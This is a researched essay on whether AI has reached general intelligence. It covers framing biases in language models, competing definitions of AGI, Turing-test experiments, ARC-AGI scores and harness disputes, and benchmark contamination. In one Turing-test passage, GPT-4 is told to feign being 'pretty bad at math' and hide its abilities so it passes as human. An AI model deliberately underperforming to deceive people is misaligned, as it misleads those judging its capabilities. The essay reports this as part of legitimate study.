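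Kahneman used "breadth" to mean what psychologists call broad framing. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong et al., 2026) uses an example from his work with Amos Tversky. When people are given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000, most take the $500. When they are given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. Yet both problems offer the same choice, between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who frames broadly looks at the totals and makes the same choice in both.

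Broad framing can also mean treating a decision as one of many. A person might refuse a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. But a hundred such tosses would win $5,000 on average, with less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money overall.

The evidence on statistical reasoning favours Kahneman. Bini and colleagues gave classic psychology questions to models from 2023 and 2024. On ten questions about beliefs, which mostly test reasoning about probability, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all ten. On questions about preferences, however, better models answered more like people. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, and the later Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Telling a model to think like a rational investor helped only modestly.

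The wording of a choice still affects newer models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) described risky choices by what would be saved or what would be lost. The loss wording cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. Among students who had read little or nothing more about the options, the difference was 19 points, but the comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain problems first. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. They chose the same option 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other.

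Kahneman said that the robot would be wiser "when it has learned enough", so these results don't refute him. But language models learn from text written by people who think narrowly, and have evidently learned to do some of the same. A programmer can make a computer frame money problems broadly by having it add up the totals before it chooses. That requires a deliberate decision about what to include, and a model may not make that decision just because it has learned more.

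### A steadier judge or a different one?

A person could nearly match the noise-free program with enough time. If the doctor with an error of 20 judged each case afresh on *n* separate days, forgetting her earlier answers, the average would have an error of 4 + 16/*n*. After 100 days that is 4.16, almost as good as the program. Kahneman's main argument therefore gives reason to expect a better judge of the same kind, one that quickly reaches an accuracy a patient person could approach. Better weights also reduce bias, but people devised Goldberg's formula and can apply it with a pencil. They can also add up totals by hand to frame a bet broadly.

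A judge of a different kind would have to make smaller errors than people do even after using all the time, averaging and formulas they could feasibly manage. Kahneman came near this idea when he praised Camerer's proposal to let machine learning search the variation that psychologists dismiss as noise, since some of it may be an unnoticed signal. Camerer's examples are mixed. When pairs of people bargained over money by moving cursors on a screen, a program that tracked the cursors predicted failed deals about as well as one that used only the sum at stake, and a program that used both did much better than either. But when programs used 175 variables to predict what people would pay for simple gambles, they did no better than Kahneman and Tversky's theory, which needed only two.

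Finding a new signal would not make a machine's judgement different in kind if people could use the signal once someone pointed it out. The signal would have to depend on so many interacting details that no team could weigh them in any feasible time. The studies of clinicians and human-AI teams cannot settle whether such judgements exist, because they measured how well people do in ordinary conditions, not how well they could do with far more time.

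## What is general intelligence, and do humans have it?

Kahneman's claim that AI was very far from general intelligence is hard to check, because people use the term in several ways. Psychologists use it for a pattern in test scores. AI researchers have used it for success in every possible environment, for the ability to learn new skills quickly, and for having all the mental abilities of an educated adult. Today's systems do well by some of these standards and badly by others. A few critics say that even people don't have general intelligence.

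### A pattern in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Researchers can estimate it as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

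Because *g* describes how people differ from one another, it doesn't measure how capable people are as a species. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations would stay the same. The correlations also don't prove that a single capacity causes them. Krakauer lists other explanations, including that each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them, and that abilities help one another develop. For instance, a child who reads well will find it easier to learn history.

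Machines need not show the same pattern. Suppose we test a calculator, a chess program and a translation program on arithmetic, chess and translation, and each scores 100 on its own task and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two tests is then −0.5, so there is no general factor.

Language models show a general factor. Researchers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in models' results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

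Part of this is because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from similar text, and developers tune them for well-known benchmarks, so the factor in models may have quite different causes from the one in people.

Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline, and the share stayed above 90 per cent when he pooled all the models.

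Language models as a group already show general intelligence in the psychometric sense. This is a weak claim, because a group of models that all perform poorly could show it too.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine or animal, however unlike a person. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

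Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

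Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0.2 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

- Specialist: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575
- Generalist: (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) × 0.6 = 0.525

The specialist scores higher because it does well in the environment that carries the most weight. If we reverse the complexities, its best environment becomes the most complex, and its score drops to 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.275. The generalist still scores 0.525.

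The reversed case resembles Legg and Hutter's example of the chess computer Deep Blue. It plays chess superbly, but its score is very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They argue that a crude program that kept a table of which action had brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it would learn at least a little in almost every environment.

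The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using simplicity to set the weights. The choice of weights matters because changing them changed the winner in the worked example. People may also care most about complex problems, such as treating cancer.

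Complexity depends partly on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and they concede that the ranking of agents can change. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the languages are simple.

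A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and say that building a practical test is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

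People have nevertheless used the definition to reach opposite conclusions about AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that a single agent combining existing programs would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the same definition when they argue that machines still fall short. Neither side calculated a score, and Yampolskiy's average over all problems leaves out the extra weight the definition gives to simple ones.

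The formula measures how good an agent's choices are, regardless of how fast it makes them. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent loses nothing by thinking for a long time before it acts. A person and a copy of that person who made the same choices a thousand times faster would get the same score.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. Two players might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. A test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided neither started with more relevant knowledge.

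On this view, a high benchmark score may show only that the developers had plenty of training data. As Krakauer summarises the argument, data can make a system more skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. This is close to Kahneman's complaint that machines needed far more examples than children do.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to language models because they have learned from so much text that a tester can rarely be sure which problems are new to them. He designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, partly to get round this. The definition is also hard to apply to people, because a tester would have to account for whatever evolution built into their brains and for their years of childhood experience.

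Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. A spam filter that copes with new spam generalises within one task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise across a family of related tasks. People generalise across everything in human experience. Chollet calls this last level "generality", but stresses that it is general only in a limited sense, because he defines it by reference to human thinking. He reserves "universality" for a system that could handle any task anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

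### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides thinking into ten abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of how human abilities fit together, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total score. The abilities are measured with adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. The table shows how two OpenAI models scored.

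| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

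GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for the three kinds of memory. It scored nothing for storing new memories, which people do constantly. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't permanently learn from what people tell it. The speed part of the test includes reaction times and moving a mouse pointer as well as arithmetic, which may help explain why a computer program scored low on it.

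The total depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90, even though it couldn't do many jobs. So GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean it was a little over halfway to AGI in time or effort. The scores also cover only models from 2023 and 2025.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds this kind of definition unusually clear about whom it compares machines with, and agrees that the 2025 systems fail it. But it points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a machine passes if it can do each task only when prompted. The checklist also can't show that a machine has surpassed people, because a system far better than any human mathematician would get 10 out of 10 for mathematics, the same as GPT-5.

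### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In a *Nature* Comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say this conclusion follows once people clear up some confusions, make fair comparisons and stop favouring humans. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, explains that the fair comparison applies the standard we already use for people, which doesn't require perfection or superintelligence. We credit a person with general intelligence for being fairly competent across many fields, and language models are competent across more fields than most people.

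Chen and colleagues also invoke Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for human in a text conversation. They think he would have accepted today's systems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that they slip from general intelligence to AGI. The difference matters because, for many people, AGI means much more than ordinary human competence. Kahneman, for example, required a machine to do everything people can do and do it better.

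At the other extreme, R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Huang meant an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars before it fades away, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A 2023 scheme called "Levels of AGI" grades systems on both depth and breadth instead of setting a single threshold. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that the scheme rated language models as "Emerging" and no deployed system as having reached the next level, "Competent".

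Standards for general intelligence have also changed. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. The Decoder reports that he still thought they could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, his boss at DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

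The most detailed reply to Chen and colleagues is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original idea of AGI, which required flexible competence in new situations, and of relying on benchmarks that developers can train for. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. Psychologists once taught pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could do this even with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

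In a more recent experiment, language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence that the models weren't judging as people do, but it shows that they lacked general intelligence only if general intelligence has to work the way it does in humans.

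Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current systems lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. These claims describe the systems of early 2026 and need checking against newer ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring from particular failures that a model lacks an ability entirely, since abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. Likewise, a model that solves some hard problems may still be unreliable on others.

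Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how the human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict text, and he thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if it behaved in ways its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. This test seems too strict, because if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it without having become any less intelligent.

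Salvaggio objects that the argument in *Nature* assumes functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. He may be right, but the objection matters more to whether machines really think than to whether they can outperform us. A machine that solved problems no human could solve would have surpassed people at problem-solving even if functionalism were false.

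Chen and colleagues have a strong case if general intelligence means broad competence at about the level of an ordinary person. They are wrong by Kahneman's definition. The best system tested in 2025 fell well short of general intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

### Are people general?

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that human intelligence is general. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) denies this. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale, and the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and Kelly thinks it would sit in a corner of any map of possible minds.

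That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions, a machine that did better than people on all of them would be smarter in a clear sense. Kelly answers that every design involves trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than we do. But trade-offs only limit what a designer can do with a given amount of resources. A general machine might be worse than a specialised one at every task and still be better than a person at all of them, if it had far more memory and computing power than a brain.

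LeCun revived the argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". People seem general to themselves, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. In a 2019 interview that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun said the illusion arises because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension, so we judge ourselves only on those we can grasp.

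Yampolskiy agrees that people aren't general, and quotes some of Chollet's examples. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They are also effectively unable to picture shapes in four or more dimensions. Yampolskiy adds tasks that programs have learned and people haven't, such as telling someone's age and sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, so these examples would be enough to show that people aren't general. The definition is so demanding that he can treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

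There is also a mathematical reason to doubt generality. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published "no free lunch" theorems showing that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To illustrate, suppose a light flashes red or green three times, and someone has to guess the third colour after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two colours are, one sequence continues with red and one with green, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight.

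This result depends on treating all the sequences as equally likely. Suppose instead that all three flashes are the same colour 80 per cent of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining 20 per cent equally. Guessing the colour that has just appeared is then right about 87 per cent of the time, because it fits the pattern, while guessing the opposite colour is right about 13 per cent of the time.

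The real world has patterns like this. Chollet himself says that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the tasks that matter in it are nothing like a random sample of all possible tasks. Yampolskiy quotes a 2017 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, which argues that neural networks succeed partly because nature tends to follow simple patterns, such as nearby things affecting each other more than distant ones. Legg and Hutter's formula makes a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight. So the theorem rules out a mind that is better than every other at all conceivable problems, but not one that is good at nearly all the problems that arise in our universe. The theorem doesn't show whether the human mind is like that.

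Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation), so in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

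Hassabis's "general" is in one way broader than Chollet's "universality", because it covers everything computable, even what no one could compute in practice. Kelly had attacked this kind of argument eight years earlier. He wrote that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time and memory, but that no real computer has unlimited amounts of either. Hassabis and LeCun therefore disagree partly because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun is describing what it does within its actual limits.

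Being able to carry out any computation also doesn't mean being able to find the right one. A person with enough patience and paper could beat the world chess champion by following a program's instructions, but someone would have to write the program first. Hassabis's examples support his argument on this point, since people both invented chess and wrote programs that play it.

LeCun's best example, again from 2019, is about vision. Each optic nerve carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of a baby's optic nerves and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see normally, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. This is a thought experiment, so nobody knows how much vision the child would recover.

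A computer could probably undo the scrambling. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so a program could measure how often each pair of fibres was active together and use the results to work out the original layout. A person with a record of the signals could do the same calculations by hand, though at one pair per second the roughly 500 billion pairs would take about 16,000 years. Knowing where every fibre belonged still wouldn't let them see through that eye.

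## How is generality tested, and what do the scores show?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Fridman brought up the Turing test, which critics thought a machine could pass too easily under some rules. Kahneman then said that wit and new metaphors would impress him. He wanted to hear things that are natural in conversation but unexpected.

Researchers have run the Turing test on several language models. They have also built puzzles, games and exams that a machine shouldn't be able to pass by imitating people.

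### Passing for a person

In the game Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing proposed comparing this with a game in which a man tries to pass for a woman. The machine does well if interrogators choose wrongly as often in this game as in the other.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known modern success at the Turing test, an experiment by Jones and Bergen. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In five-minute games, interrogators identified the machine correctly in 24 per cent of 147 games with one group of participants and 31 per cent of 107 with another. Guessing would have been right half the time, so interrogators picked the model as the human more often than they picked the actual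 human. When Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games with GPT-5, interrogators were right 41 per cent of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues think such claims are premature because the tests behind them had time limits and didn't follow Turing's instructions. They ran both of Turing's games in New Zealand with no time limit. Interrogators picked out the computer in 36 of 37 games, but the man in only 16 of 37, so the computer failed badly by Turing's standard. But it ran GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model told to write formally and make frequent grammatical errors, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

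A more recent experiment also had no time limit, and the machine passed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to do worse than in English because it had presumably seen much less Finnish text. They asked the model to write its own instructions for playing a human and matched the length of its answers to the human's. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the final verdicts were right, 16 wrong and 3 too unsure to count either way. With so few games, Finns may still have some skill at telling the model from a human. By a standard calculation, a result like this could occur by chance even if right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by two to one in the long run.

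Judges did worst when they relied on style, and were wrong much more often than right in the 58 exchanges where they did so. One judge took a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as signs of a person. Judges seem to have done better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though they tried this in only 24 exchanges.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Passing can also require a machine to hide its abilities. In one earlier experiment, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4 to be "pretty bad at math", because a player who multiplied large numbers instantly would be recognised as a machine. None of these experiments scored wit or new metaphors, so they don't show whether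 Kahneman would have been impressed.

### A puzzle with a new rule

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test how efficiently a system learns something new, using visual puzzles instead of conversation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, but the invented example that follows is tiny. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

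```
         Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Before   R . .        . . .        . . B        . . .
         . . .        . B .        . . .        . . .
         . . .        . . .        . . .        . R .

After    R R R        . B .        . . B        ? ? ?
         . . .        . B .        . . B        ? ? ?
         . . .        . B .        . . B        ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule might be that a coloured cell spreads along its row. The second rules that out, because the blue cell spreads up and down. Cells in a corner might spread sideways and cells in the middle vertically, but in the third example a blue cell in a corner also spreads vertically, so the direction must depend on colour. The red cell in the test should therefore fill the bottom row.

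The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects and directions. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the test's first version, released in 2019. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Training language models on more text helped little. Scores rose sharply only when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

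The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. A harder version of the example above might have a red line cross a blue one, so the solver would also have to work out which colour goes on top. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists making brute-force search less effective as one of its goals. The puzzles take people about five minutes each. In July 2026, only sixteen months after the second version appeared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on it and 97.5 per cent on the first.

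### From puzzles to games

The foundation released the third version in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The games contain no words or numbers and avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". The earlier puzzles gave the player the evidence, but here the player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

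The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It does not mean that a typical person could finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. If a typical successful player finished a level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as the person on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 per cent.

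A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the AI failed to understand a game. An AI that finished every level but took five times as many actions as the person would score only 4 per cent. The penalty is harsh because a program can solve many levels by searching methodically. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing in advance and kept track of which actions it had tried in each situation. It typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of the games, far more than the language models of the time.

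The score counts only actions in the game, so an AI can do any amount of computing between moves without losing points. It measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game, not how fast the player thinks.

When the games came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent. The first published scores were lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37 per cent, for a Google model, measured against the second-best of ten human players. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

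### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with another. Both scores are for the same model on the same set of games, so the difference doesn't show progress over time.

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the hidden reasoning between moves and condense older parts of a long session to make room for more.

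OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning the model does, and the foundation tested every setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping Astra's reasoning raised its score more than having it reason more. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best score with the standard harness. A model on that setting may still work things out in its replies, so the result doesn't prove that the games need no reasoning.

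Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, with Sol's from the standard one, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise.

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test held Sol back. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's score with the extra settings at 38.3 per cent. That is almost five times 7.8 per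 cent, but OpenAI's headline says "tripled", so the two figures may not come from exactly the same test.

Chollet replied that developers shouldn't use a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. An earlier experiment shows how much such knowledge can raise a score. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that Duke University researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, where the researchers' strategy didn't apply, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

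The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy, so Astra deserves most of the credit for what it worked out. The human testers could also remember what they had just tried. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to how well the whole Astra product handles an unfamiliar game, but the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions.

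With the adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Exams for experts

While ARC-AGI is designed to require almost no knowledge, FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of problems hard enough to challenge professional mathematicians. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. OpenAI claims 98 per cent for Astra. Epoch's figure is 97.6 per cent, on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close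 to the maximum to tell them apart.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, from ancient languages to the anatomy of birds. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI collected its questions, about 2,500 in all, from specialists. Leading models got fewer than 10 per cent right when the test came out in January 2025. By that November, Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools such as web search.

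Scores on these exams show that a model can answer very difficult questions in many fields. They are weaker evidence that it could learn a field it had never read about, because it may already have read most of what the specialists know.

### Why a perfect score can mislead

A model may have seen a test's questions before, a problem researchers call contamination. It's hard to rule out when developers train on much of the internet. The foundation found a hint of it while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the code ARC uses. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had memorised any answers.

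Tests also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 per cent. A higher score could mean that the model had already seen the answers the faulty checks expect, and the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed faults in 42 per cent of its problems.

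Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination, but it doesn't stop developers from training for the test. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the ones that worked. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. For the third version, it made the private games quite different from the 25 it published.

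Some inconclusive evidence suggests that such training helped Opus 5. The foundation attributed the model's success to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. It also reports that the model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it.

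Finally, a test can leave out important abilities. The ARC games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. The designers meant each game to be solvable in about 20 minutes. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. A model could finish every game and still be unable to manage a project for a year or notice that a colleague is upset. These tests also can't show that machines surpass people in kind, because ordinary people can solve the ARC games, and mathematicians knew the answers to the FrontierMath problems before any machine tried them.

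### Does success on many tests add up?

Each of these doubts concerns a single test, and shortcuts are a less plausible explanation for success on all of them. Practice at grid puzzles won't help a model pass as a Finn, and knowing advanced mathematics won't help it work out what a coloured button does in an unfamiliar game. If a model with no general ability had a 50% chance of finding a shortcut through any one test, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four unrelated tests that way.

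That calculation is too generous, because developers know which tests attract attention and can prepare for all of them. Different models also passed different tests. ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish, while Astra got the top scores in mathematics and games. Even so, Astra did extremely well in both, and they have very little in common.

The history of ARC-AGI supports both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90 per cent on the first two versions but 7.8 per cent on the third with the standard harness. Its mastery of two tests of general reasoning did not carry over to another by the same designers, although the score was low partly because the harness limited its memory. But AI systems have beaten each version faster than the last. The first took about five years, the second little more than one and the third less than six months. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn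 when AGI arrives*, published soon after the third version's release, reports Chollet as saying that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

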